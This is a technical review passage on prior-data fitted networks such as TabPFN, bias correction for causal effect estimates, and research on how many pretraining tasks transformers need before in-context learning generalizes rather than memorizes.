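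A simple smoother estimates the probability of a positive label at a query point as the share of positive labels within some distance of it. If the distance is fixed, more data reduces the sampling error but not the error from averaging over a region where the true probability may vary. If the distance shrinks at a suitable rate as the dataset grows, both errors vanish.

Attention works more like the fixed distance. It gives more weight to examples that resemble the query, but distant examples still get some. Adding data from the same source adds near and distant examples in the same proportions, so the total influence of the distant ones doesn't fade. The prediction converges to a fixed function that will usually differ from the truth. The bias may still fall within the range of sizes used in pretraining, because several attention heads can together select a suitable rule. Nagler sees no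 reason to expect the bias to fall beyond that range.

He tested this on TabPFN with 500 simulated datasets. Each had five normally distributed features, and the probability of a positive label was a sine wave in their sum. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of rows, but the bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows, before it reached zero.

Nagler then gave the same network only the examples nearest to each query, about n^(4/9) of the n available, or 22 out of 1,000. With this change, the bias continued to fall beyond 1,000 rows, but the variance was slightly higher.

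Restricting the context to nearby examples can also help with a wrong prior. Suppose the prior contains only lines through the origin, but the true function is y = x². At x = 1, where the true value is 1, the full context leads to a prediction of 3. A context restricted to inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 leads to about 1.01, because one of the lines fits the curve well near that point. However, neighborhoods become sparse when there are many features. By Nagler's formula, 50 features would leave only two examples out of 1,000.

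The experiment doesn't show how much of TabPFN's bias came from its prior and how much from its architecture, because nobody knows how close this sine wave was to the tasks TabPFN was trained on. The proofs cover only one attention layer, though Nagler thinks they likely extend to deeper networks. Current models also train on much larger tables, which should move the point where the bias stops falling.

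### Estimating an average instead of each label

Some users want a single number, such as the average effect of a drug, and don't need accurate predictions for every patient. In such cases, it is possible to correct for a poor prior. These cases also show that a prior can cause problems even when its support includes the truth, because it may give realistic cases very little weight.

Suppose half of all patients are severe cases and the rest are mild. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severe patients score 50 on a health scale without the drug and 60 with it, while mild patients score 80 without it and 90 with it, so the drug adds 10 points for everyone. But treated patients average 66 and untreated patients average 74, so a raw comparison gives an effect of −8. The 18-point gap between the true effect and the raw comparison is the *observed confounding*.

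Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, measured observed confounding in simulated datasets based on the priors of TabPFN and two causal PFNs, and found it tightly clustered around zero. A prior like this pulls the estimated effect towards the unadjusted difference between treated and untreated groups. If the prior is broad enough, the bias can still vanish with more data, but it may shrink more slowly than 1/√n, the rate at which a good uncertainty interval narrows. The interval can then become narrow while its center is still wrong.

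Their remedy adds a correction based on the prediction errors. Let A be 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and π(X) the estimated probability of treatment. The corrected effect is

average of [ μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) ] + average of [ (A − π(X)) / ( π(X)(1 − π(X)) ) · (Y − μ_A(X)) ]

In the example, suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts 66 for every treated patient and 74 for every untreated one. The first average is then −8. With the correct treatment probabilities, the second is 18, and the sum is the true effect of 10. So even with a badly wrong outcome model, the estimate converges to the true effect with more data if the treatment probabilities are right, as they can be in a randomized trial. In general, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If both models improve with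 more data, this product shrinks faster than either error alone.

The Bayesian version of this correction needs random draws of whole functions, but a PFN gives a separate distribution for each query. Melnychuk and colleagues recover such draws by simulating additional data from the PFN's predictions and updating on that data. They use the network only for the initial prediction and compute the updates with a faster formula.

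The goal is for the posterior of the effect to approach the normal distribution of an efficient classical estimator, so that the choice of prior no longer matters. On synthetic data with strong confounding, the correction brought the results closer to this. But the product of the two errors has to shrink faster than 1/√n, and with TabPFN it did so only up to about 5,000 training rows. Melnychuk and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates of treatment probabilities near 0 or 1, and consider current PFNs mainly useful for medium-sized datasets.

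They also ran tests on 77 benchmark datasets, ten times each. They compared two corrected and two uncorrected versions of TabPFN, and in 71% of runs the version closest to the efficient distribution was a corrected one. The results were mixed for CausalPFN, a network pretrained specifically for causal effects. In one of its two settings, the uncorrected version beat both corrected ones in 54% of runs.

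*Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel, 2026) builds the correction into pretraining. It starts from a PFN that outputs the exact posterior for an average. This PFN is optimal on average over the prior, but for a particular true distribution its posterior may narrow only as fast as the posterior for the entire outcome function, which is much harder to learn than a single average.

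A more diverse prior can further slow the decline in error as context size grows. In tests of TabPFN versions 2, 2.5 and 3, the error in the estimated outcome function fell more slowly with context size in each newer version. The tests used only 24 true functions with one dataset each, and a slower decline doesn't necessarily mean a larger error at any given context size.

One proposed change to pretraining replaces the true average, which the network normally learns to predict, with a corrected estimate computed from the simulated dataset. For a simple mean, this estimate is a randomly reweighted sample mean, so the prior no longer affects the target, although training still covers only datasets from the prior. A second proposed change modifies the prior by perturbing each simulated distribution in the direction that makes the average hardest to estimate. This lets the posterior move more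 freely in that direction when the data support it.

Both changes were tested by training standard and corrected networks to estimate average treatment effects, then evaluating them on cases with unusually strong confounding. With 5 covariates, the corrected networks were often more accurate from 1,024 rows upwards. With 10 covariates, they were often more accurate only at 2,048 rows, the largest size tested. But all networks, including the corrected ones, moved further from the efficient distribution as the context grew, which suggests that amortization error and errors in the underlying models still mattered.

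These test cases had roughly the same support as the pretraining prior, and the theorems assume that the true distribution lies within the prior's support. The evidence therefore covers tasks that are rare under the prior, but not tasks that it excludes. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) trains a PFN to compute bounds on causal effects when some confounders may be unmeasured, and warns that these bounds can be miscalibrated if the prior differs substantially from the real data.

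## How many pretraining tasks does a transformer need before it can solve new ones?

In the experiment that raised this question, a small transformer needed between 16,000 and 33,000 pretraining tasks. Additional training made it better at new tasks above that threshold but worse below it. The threshold depends on the dimension of the problem, the size of the model, and what counts as solving new tasks. Some theories put it at only a handful of tasks per input dimension.

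In nearly all of this work, the new tasks come from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks. They are new only in that the transformer wasn't trained on them.

### Two Bayesian answers for one finite list

In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiment, all pretraining tasks came from a fixed list of M weight vectors, each with eight entries drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each training sequence of 16 examples used one vector w picked at random from the list, with fresh inputs and fresh noise of variance σ² = 0.25. *Task diversity* here means M, the number of distinct weight vectors.

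Every model was trained on 128 million sequences (500,000 steps of 256 sequences each), regardless of M. That is 2 million sequences per task with 64 tasks, and about 3,900 with 32,768 tasks.

Two exact Bayesian predictors serve as references. The *memorizing predictor* has the list itself as its prior. Its estimate of w is a weighted average of the listed vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

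The sum inside the exponential runs over the examples in the context, so a listed vector that fits them badly loses weight quickly. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) predictor.

The *generalizing predictor* has the full normal distribution as its prior. It is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the context inputs and y holds their outputs. Without the term σ²I this would be ordinary least squares. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero. Both predictors answer a query x with ŵ·x.

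For any finite list, dMMSE has the lowest possible pretraining loss. A perfectly trained network would therefore implement dMMSE, however long the list.

### An example with two slopes

Suppose there is one input and the list contains two slopes, +1 and −1. The true slope is 0.3, and the context has one example, x = 1 and y = 0.3.

The slope +1 misses this example by 0.7 and the slope −1 misses it by 1.3. With noise variance 0.25, the slopes have weights proportional to e^(−0.98) and e^(−3.38), or 91.7% and 8.3%. The dMMSE estimate is therefore 0.917 − 0.083, or about 0.83. Ridge gives 0.3 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.24.

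The dMMSE and ridge estimates move further apart with more data. After four identical examples, dMMSE estimates 0.9999 and ridge estimates 0.28. As examples accumulate, ridge converges to the true value of 0.3, but dMMSE converges to +1, the closest listed task, because its prior is again misspecified and does not include 0.3.

However, dMMSE is much better on the listed slopes. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated slope after one example at x = 1, averaged over noise and slopes.

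| Predictor | Slopes from the list (+1 or −1) | New slopes from a standard normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| dMMSE | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Ridge | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A model that behaves like ridge has almost three times the error of dMMSE on the pretraining tasks. The pretraining loss penalizes this extra error and doesn't measure accuracy on new slopes, so there is no obvious reason to expect a transformer trained on a finite list of slopes to end up near ridge.

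### What the transformers learned

With up to about 2⁶ = 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved as theory suggests an ideal network would. Its error closely followed that of dMMSE, so it was accurate on those tasks and inaccurate on new ones.

As the list of pretraining tasks grew, the transformer's predictions moved away from dMMSE's and towards ridge's. dMMSE also approaches ridge as the list grows, but the transformer got close with a much shorter list. Its error was far lower than dMMSE's on new tasks but higher on listed ones, so it had not fully minimized its training loss.

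This change was gradual, with no visible jump at any particular M. The threshold appeared when Raventós and colleagues kept the list fixed and trained on more sequences, by raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and then 1,024. For lists of up to 2¹⁴ tasks, the model moved towards dMMSE, as one would expect, since more sequences per task should make the list easier to learn. From 2¹⁵ tasks on, the model moved closer to ridge instead, on both new and listed tasks. The crossover was in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps and left the batch size unchanged.

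The threshold is the list length at which the effect of additional training changes direction. The model first becomes useful on new tasks at a length well below this. Raventós and colleagues extrapolate from finite runs that with unlimited training, the gradual change would sharpen into a sudden switch from dMMSE to ridge, but later work disputes this.

A list of 2¹⁵ vectors covers eight-dimensional space thinly. By a rough calculation, the nearest listed vector is about 0.9 away from a typical new one, and halving that distance would take about 2⁸ = 256 times as many tasks. Using the nearest vector to predict would add about 0.8 to the mean squared error, more than three times the noise variance, so looking up the nearest known task can't explain the transformer's accuracy.

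Two further tests support this. In the first, the new tasks lay on a path between two task vectors from the pretraining list. Raventós and colleagues rescaled each point on the path to the endpoints' average length, because the midpoint of two random vectors would otherwise be unusually short. With 2⁵ pretraining tasks, the transformer matched dMMSE along the whole path, and both did badly in the middle. With 2¹⁰, it beat dMMSE in the middle but was still worse than ridge. With 2¹⁵, it was as good as ridge along the whole path, while dMMSE still did badly in the middle.

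The second test checked whether the transformer simply remembers a long list of vectors imprecisely, which would look a bit like a continuous distribution. Raventós and colleagues modeled this by replacing each listed vector in the prior with a small normal distribution centered on it, and chose the width that gave the best results on new tasks. From 2¹³ tasks upwards, the transformer still beat this *smoothed dMMSE*.

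The test is good evidence against simple blurring, but it doesn't rule out every kind of imprecise memory. If each vector is blurred with variance ε² in every direction, the smoothed prior has a total variance of about 1 + ε², which is wider than the true distribution. A version that also pulled the centers towards zero would avoid this disadvantage.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold rises roughly in proportion to the dimension of the problem. Raventós and colleagues tested a larger transformer on problems with 8, 16 and 32 inputs. Each context contained twice as many examples as inputs, and they scaled the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The thresholds were roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension.

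Three points, each known only to within a factor of two, are weak evidence for a linear law, but they rule out the exponential growth that covering the task space would require. With 2²⁰ tasks, the largest number tested, the transformer stayed about equally close to ridge regression at all dimensions, while dMMSE got further from it as the dimension grew.

Smaller models had a lower threshold. A transformer with 4 layers and 64-dimensional embeddings had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, compared with 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ for the standard model with 8 layers and 128 dimensions. Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the standard model had no effect. Past the threshold, the small model's predictions were still further from those of ridge regression than the standard model's were.

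Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, also lowered the threshold. But with more weight decay, the predictions beyond the threshold matched ridge regression less closely.

The result also held when the entries of the weight vectors came from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. Ridge regression isn't optimal for Laplace weights, so the reference was a transformer trained with a new task in every sequence.

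### What "new" means here

Every new task in these tests is drawn from the same normal distribution as the pretraining tasks, so it is outside the prior only if the prior means the list of pretraining tasks rather than that distribution. A weight vector ten times longer than usual would be extremely improbable under the distribution, and a curved function would be outside its support. The threshold therefore doesn't indicate whether a transformer can handle either one.

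TabICLv2's 35 million pretraining datasets are also a finite sample from a generator, so the network could learn either the posterior predictive distribution for the generator or something tied to the particular datasets it saw. The results of Raventós and colleagues give some reason to expect the former, especially as their models saw each task thousands of times, while PFN training normally draws a new task for every dataset. They don't show how the network would behave on real tables that the generator could never have produced.

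### Counting tasks for a simplified transformer

Most theories of task diversity replace the transformer with *linear attention*, a single attention layer without the softmax. For regression with d inputs and n examples, a common simplified form predicts

ŷ = x · Γ (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ xⱼ

where x is the query and Γ is a d × d matrix that pretraining has to find. The sum is a crude estimate of the weight vector, since it is large in directions where the output rises with the input, and Γ corrects it for the spread of the inputs and for noise. This is the same computation as one step of gradient descent from zero, with Γ as the step size.

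In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) derived an upper bound on the number of tasks this model needs. They assume that each of the T training sequences has its own task. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the excess error is at most of order d²/T for large T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The d² makes sense because Γ has d² entries to estimate.

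If the inputs vary mostly in a few directions, far fewer tasks are enough. When each direction has half the variance of the one before, the bound doesn't depend on the input dimension d. In simulations with such inputs, raising d from 10 to 100 barely changed the error.

Wu and colleagues also show that the fully trained model is about as accurate as the best ridge regression, but only if test contexts are about as long as those in pretraining. Ridge adjusts to the context length, whereas a fixed Γ has the correction for one length built in. Their bound gives a sufficient number of tasks and involves no threshold.

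*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) works out the entire course of training for a similar model without label noise, again with a separate task for each training sequence. With 10 inputs and contexts of 100 examples, training on 10 sequences drove the training loss close to zero while the test loss rose. With 100 sequences, the test loss fell throughout training.

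In the simplest version of their model, the boundary between the two regimes lies somewhat above d² sequences. Below d², there are more parameters than sequences, so the data leave some combinations of parameters undetermined. The model here memorizes the answers to individual sequences, whereas the model in Raventós and colleagues' experiment memorizes a list of tasks and still predicts accurately on new data from those tasks.

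A theory has to let tasks repeat to separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the amount of data. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) draw the tasks for n training sequences from a list of k tasks. They calculate the error on listed tasks and on new ones as the input dimension d goes to infinity, with the ratios k/d, n/d² and (context length)/d held constant. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the results.

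They measure generalization by the gap between the two errors. For very long contexts and very large training sets, the gap is proportional to 1 − k/d when k is smaller than d, and zero when k is larger. At finite sizes, it shrinks in proportion to d/k. The turning point at k = d makes sense because fewer than d vectors can't span a d-dimensional space, so the list has no information about some directions. dMMSE would need a number of tasks exponential in d to close the gap.

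*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) extends this to lists drawn from distributions in which some directions are more common than others. The transition stays at k = d regardless of which distribution the test tasks come from.

For eight-dimensional inputs, Lu and colleagues' theory puts the turning point at 8 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found one above 16,000. Both numbers grow roughly linearly with the dimension. The first is the number of pretraining tasks at which the error on new tasks falls to the error on pretraining tasks, and the second is the number at which more training stops making the model specialize in the pretraining tasks. Linear attention can't fully specialize in this way because it can't represent dMMSE, whose weights are exponential in the squared errors.

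Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with softmax attention, and the gap closed at slightly fewer than d tasks. However, these models trained on only 10d² sequences (4,000 to 64,000, depending on d), compared with 128 million in the earlier experiment, so they may have had too little data to learn the list.

The number of tasks needed also depends on how a model represents its inputs. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two models on tasks where the output is a fixed curve applied to the input's component along some direction. The direction changes from task to task, and the pretraining directions come from a finite list. The *kernel learner* computes a fixed set of nonlinear features, then applies linear attention to them. The *feature learner* applies linear attention to the raw inputs, then passes the result through a learned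 curve.

In one test, the inputs had 32 dimensions, the kernel learner used 559 features, and the list had 24 directions. After 1.2 million training sequences, the kernel learner had an error of 0.037 on listed directions and 0.657 on new ones, where always guessing the average would give 1. The feature learner's errors were 0.046 and 0.354, respectively. In the theory, the length of the list matters relative to the number of features for the kernel learner and relative to the number of input dimensions for the feature learner, so the kernel learner needs a much longer list. With enough tasks and training data, each model has the same error on new directions as on listed ones. Gu and colleagues derived most of these predictions with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't rigorous, but the predictions matched their experiments well.

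### Theories in which the model can memorize the list

Two theories from late 2026 cover models that can learn the memorizing predictor. Both predict that these models learn the generalizing predictor first and then, with enough data, the memorizing one.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) replace regression with simple documents in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*. Each task is a topic, which is a probability distribution over K symbols, and each document is a series of independent draws from one topic. Pretraining uses D topics, N documents and T symbols per document. The memorizing predictor infers which of the D topics the document comes from. The generalizing predictor uses only the symbol counts in the document. After t symbols, of which c were "a", it gives "a" a probability of (c + 1)/(t + K).

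Learning the counting rule and memorizing the topics require different amounts of data. The counting rule is nearly linear in the counts, and the number of documents a model needs to find it doesn't depend on the number of topics. To memorize the topics, the model has to estimate about DK probabilities. The best possible learner still has an excess loss of about DK/(2NT), so NT has to be much larger than DK. If there are enough topics, the counting rule therefore appears first, and it dominates for longer as topics are added.

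This theory closely matched the behavior of one-layer transformers without any fitted parameters. With 64 symbols and 32 topics, the trained model matched the memorizing predictor, and on new topics it did worse than guessing all symbols with equal probability. With 8,192 topics, it matched the counting rule on both old and new topics. In this theory, the number of topics required depends on the amount of training, so no fixed number remains sufficient as training continues.

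*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) uses kernel regression instead of a transformer on the regression task of Raventós and colleagues. Kernel regression fits a function from a very flexible family, and here it first learns the terms of low polynomial degree in the context and query values. With few training sequences, the fitted function depends only on the average of the listed tasks. With more, it also includes terms of degree three, such as the product of the query, an example's input and that example's output, and is close to ridge regression. With still more sequences, it learns the higher-degree terms, and its predictions move towards dMMSE.

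The two-slope example shows why ridge appears along the way. After one example at x = 1, the dMMSE estimate is a curve in y that rises steeply from −1 to +1. The straight line that best approximates this curve on data from the list is 0.8y, which is the ridge estimate. The two match because the best line depends only on the mean and variance of the listed slopes, and +1 and −1 have mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard normal distribution. The difference between dMMSE and ridge comes entirely from properties of the list other than its mean and variance.

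Turnbull and Simon conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how closely the list of tasks resembles a normal distribution. Longer random lists resemble one more closely, which would explain why the number seemed to matter most. In experiments with transformers, they removed higher-order statistics from the list without changing its length, and the models took substantially longer to memorize it. Their kernel regression experiments used 5 inputs, 16 tasks and up to 50,000 training sequences. The predicted curves continue to 10¹² sequences, so only theory supports the later part of the path towards dMMSE.

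Neither theory directly yields the figure of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ tasks. A list of 2¹⁵ vectors with eight entries each contains about 262,000 numbers. Raventós and colleagues trained their transformer on about 2 billion outputs, nearly 8,000 for each number in the list. If Cagnetta and Christensen's way of counting also applies to regression, that was more than enough data to learn the list, so a lack of data can't explain why the transformer stayed close to ridge regression.

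## Why does the model learn the more general rule, and does it keep it?

A small transformer seems to learn the generalizing predictor first because that predictor is easier to learn than a long list of tasks. The model often doesn't keep it. When task diversity is moderate, further training makes the model memorize its training tasks instead. Researchers disagree about whether this also happens at high diversity, and no experiment has settled the question.

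On any finite list of tasks, the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss than the generalizing one, so the loss doesn't explain why the generalizing predictor appears. Most suboptimal predictors would be useless on new tasks. An explanation therefore has to cover why the model ends up near this particular one, and why it sometimes moves away later.

### Generalizing first, memorizing later

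Researchers call this temporary generalization *transience*. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked it as they trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on the familiar eight-input regression problem, using lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks.

With up to 128 tasks, the finished models behaved like dMMSE, the memorizing predictor. With 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 their behavior was between the two. Models trained on 16 to 128 tasks showed transience, meaning that their error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of dMMSE.

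The boundary here is far below the 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ tasks that Raventós and colleagues reported. One reason is that this boundary is based on how models behave once training is finished, while theirs is the number of tasks at which the effect of additional training reverses.

The models' predictions on a pretraining task followed the same detour. Carroll and colleagues recorded every model's predictions on the same 512 sequences at many points in training, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the predictions varied. The analysis used no information about ridge regression or dMMSE, yet the second-strongest direction roughly matched the difference between the two. Models trained on few tasks moved straight to dMMSE, while models trained on more tasks first curved towards ridge regression. The two strongest directions captured only 27.5% of the variation.

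Transience is mainly a concern when tasks repeat many times, which they normally don't in PFN training.

### A tradeoff between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both stages with one formula. They describe the model's output as a weighted average:

output = p × (memorizing prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalizing prediction)

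They call this a hierarchical Bayesian model, because it averages over two predictors that are themselves Bayesian averages over tasks. The weight is p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where η is the log-odds of the memorizing predictor:

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

- N is the number of training steps.
- ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the pretraining tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. It is positive, and it shrinks as the list of tasks grows.
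- K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two predictors, measured in bits.
- α controls how quickly the value of further training declines, β controls how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets the scale of the first term. Wurgaft and colleagues fit these three numbers to the transformer's outputs.

The formula compares the two predictors using Bayes' rule, which adds the evidence from the data to the prior log-odds. The prior gives each predictor a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), which favors simpler predictors and produces the second term, the complexity penalty.

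For the first term, a learner that used its data perfectly would gain evidence of ΔL per step, or N·ΔL in total. Neural networks learn less efficiently, so Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the network's excess loss after n steps is proportional to 1/n^α, as in known scaling laws. The sum of this excess loss over N steps grows as N^(1−α), and they use the sum as the effective number of steps. This part of the derivation is heuristic. For example, they treat γ as one constant, although it contains the predictor's average loss, which differs between the two predictors.

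The length of the shortest program for a predictor can't be computed, so it is estimated by compressing the predictor's Python code and any data it needs with four standard compression programs and taking the smallest result. The memorizing predictor has to store the whole list of tasks, so K_mem grows with the list, while K_gen, the value for the generalizing predictor, stays the same.

Early in training, N is small and the complexity penalty dominates, so p is close to zero and the model generalizes. As N grows, the loss term catches up. The two predictors have equal weight when η = 0. If P stands for the complexity penalty, this means γ N^(1−α) ΔL = P, and the crossover time is

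N* = [ P / (γ ΔL) ]^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the penalty quadruples the crossover time. For example, if γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and P = 20, the crossover comes at (20/0.1)² = 40,000 steps. With P = 40, it comes at 160,000.

The switch is fairly quick once it begins. In the example with P = 20, the memorizing predictor's weight rises from 0.005% after 10,000 steps to 12% after 32,400, 88% after 48,400 and 99.995% after 90,000.

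A longer list delays the crossover by raising the penalty and shrinking ΔL. Doubling the penalty and halving ΔL would multiply the crossover time in the example by 16, to 640,000 steps. On this account, a model with a long list can appear to generalize permanently only because the experiment ended before the crossover.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings.

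| Setting | What the model predicts | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The type of the next ball from an urn with an unknown mix | Count each type in the context and add one |
| Linear regression | The output for a new input | Ridge regression |
| Classification | The label of a noisy item that also appears in the context | Copy the labels of similar items in the context |

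They trained transformers for 100,000 steps on lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks. For each combination of setting, network width, context length and dimension, they fitted the three parameters on 80% of the pairs of training time and list length, and held out the rest. Over 72 fits, the average R² in linear regression was 0.97. In classification, the formula's predictions agreed with the transformer's 92% of the time, and for balls and urns the average rank correlation was 0.97.

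A formula can do well on these measures just by picking the right predictor, because the transformer is close to one of the two in most conditions. A better test is whether the formula gets the weight p right. To check this, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the *relative distance*, which is 0 if the transformer matches the generalizing predictor and 1 if it matches the memorizing one. Its correlation with p was 0.98 or 0.99 in each setting, although they had not fitted the formula to this distance.

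The formula also needs all three parameters. Without β, it penalized complexity much too strongly, and without α, it predicted memorization much too early. Wider networks had a smaller fitted β and memorized more.

The complexity measure is a weak point. In three classification conditions, the compressed sizes of the two predictors were about equal for short lists, although the transformer clearly memorized. The formula fitted well only after Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor by five. They also fitted the formula only to sequences from pretraining tasks, so the good fit doesn't show that the same weighted average describes predictions on new tasks.

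Turnbull and Simon found that transformers take longer to memorize a list of tasks without higher-order statistics, which is evidence against measuring complexity by the length of the list. All three of their lists had 256 tasks and the same mean and covariance. One was an ordinary random sample. The other two were symmetric around zero, one with fourth-order statistics at 30% of their original size and the other with none. The model trained on the 30% list memorized later than the one trained on the ordinary list, and the model trained on the list with no fourth-order statistics kept generalizing for the whole run.

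A compression program would need about the same number of bits for each of the two symmetric lists. Turnbull and Simon also report that the memorizing predictors for the three lists differed only slightly in loss, too little to explain the delays. The formula would therefore predict similar crossover times. Compressed file size seems to be only a rough measure of how hard a list is for a network to memorize.

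The same paper includes an extreme case, a network with fixed random features in which only the last layer learns. With three inputs and just four training tasks, chosen to have zero mean and equal variance in every direction, the network solved new tasks almost perfectly. It still hadn't memorized the four tasks after a billion training sequences, although according to the theory it eventually would.

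### Measuring complexity inside the network

Carroll and colleagues also explain transience by a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but they measure complexity in the trained network itself. Their measure, the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), is roughly the number of parameters a solution effectively uses. The LLC is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

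The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference over the weights of models such as neural networks. With n training examples, the log posterior probability of the region around a solution is, up to smaller terms and a shared constant,

−n · loss − LLC · log n

Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss lower by a and an LLC higher by b than ridge regression. The posterior favors ridge regression until n·a exceeds b·log n. With a = 0.01, this happens at about 9,100 examples if b = 10 and about 19,800 if b = 20. Doubling b slightly more than doubles the crossover time in this example, while the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues with α = 0.5 would quadruple it.

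To estimate the LLC, Carroll and colleagues ran eight random walks from the trained weights. A pull towards low loss and a weak pull towards the starting point kept each walk close to those weights. They discarded the first 2,500 of 4,000 steps, averaged the loss over the rest, subtracted the starting loss, and multiplied the difference by a constant.

For models that ended up as memorizers, the estimated complexity rose with the number of tasks. It passed that of the ridge solution at around the number of tasks where transience began, as the explanation requires. With fewer tasks, memorizing has both lower loss and lower complexity than ridge regression, so neither favors learning ridge regression first.

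The evidence is weaker on longer lists. The LLC estimate stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues take as a sign that these models only partly implement dMMSE. On the longest lists, no model became a memorizer, so there was no memorizer to measure. The theory also describes Bayesian inference over weights, but transformers learn by gradient descent. Carroll and colleagues present the match as qualitative and leave open what principle governs training.

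### A race between two parts of the network

In a rival account, different parts of the network learn the two solutions, and which solution appears depends on how fast each part learns. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) develops this account for a classification task. A fixed dataset contains K items, each with a random label. The model receives 100 labeled items and then one of them again without its label. It can memorize all K labels, or it can find the matching item in the context and copy its label.

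A one-layer transformer memorized with far fewer than 10,000 items and learned to copy with far more. Near 10,000, training runs with different random seeds ended up either memorizing or copying, with few in between.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model that adds the outputs of two separate parts. A feedforward network sees only the query item and can memorize its label, while an attention head compares the query with the context and can copy. At first, the copying part learns at a rate proportional to

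c / (number of context items)

where c is the average probability that the memorizing part still gives to the wrong label. This starts at about 0.5. Once memorization has reduced it to 0.05, the copying part learns ten times more slowly. If memorization finishes first, no error remains to drive copying, and it never develops. A larger K slows memorization but not copying, so beyond some K copying wins.

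This explains why seeds split, since small differences in the initial parameters can determine which rule the model learns when neither has a clear advantage. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives only one weight for each combination of training time and list length, so it would need an added source of randomness to produce this split.

The explanation for why the model later loses the general rule applies less widely. In the one-layer transformer, copying faded only when the penalty on large weights was stronger for the attention head than for the feedforward network. This is probably because the context always contains the answer in this task, so memorizing would do little to lower the loss of a model that already copies well. In regression, memorizing the tasks always gives a lower loss, which can cause the model to shift from the general rule to memorization even without such a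 penalty.

### Two thresholds in one model

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) combines the race with a limit on capacity. The tasks are Markov chains with ten symbols, where the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. A two-layer transformer receives a sequence from one of K fixed chains and predicts the next symbol.

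The general method finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and checks what followed them. The second attention layer does this matching. When the model memorizes, the same layer instead averages information about neighboring pairs over the whole sequence, which produces an internal code for the chain. A later feedforward layer turns this code into the chain's stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the code for one chain with the code for another, the model predicted according to the second chain.

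They found that the general method first appears above about 94 chains, and tested whether a race between learning this method and memorizing the chains sets that threshold. Slowing the learning of the general method without changing the architecture roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the feedforward layer the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorization, raised it about tenfold. Limited capacity can't explain the doubling, because the network could represent exactly the same functions as before. The two predictors and their losses also stayed the same, so the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues could account for the doubling only with new fitted parameters.

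Above 94 chains, the general method was at first transient. Memorization took longer to replace it as K grew, and the delay rose so steeply that Gibson and colleagues fitted it with a curve that becomes infinite at a finite K:

delay ∝ (7,000 − K)^(−2)

If we ignore an offset in the fit, the delay at 6,300 chains would be 25 times the delay at 3,500. Memorization would never take over above about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate of this limit, based on the share of chains that the model memorizes, is about 5,000.

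Gibson and colleagues attribute this second threshold to capacity. A chain with ten symbols has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000. In a simplified network with only the memorizing mechanism, the limit depended mostly on the size of the internal code and the layers that decode it. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder reduced the limit by a factor of ten.

### Does the general rule last?

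Raventós and colleagues saw no return to memorization above their threshold, even when they trained their smaller transformer for 2 million steps, four times the usual number, on batches of 512 sequences. With up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the model came closest to ridge regression at a time proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, and then moved away from it. Doubling the number of tasks therefore delayed this turning point by only about 39%.

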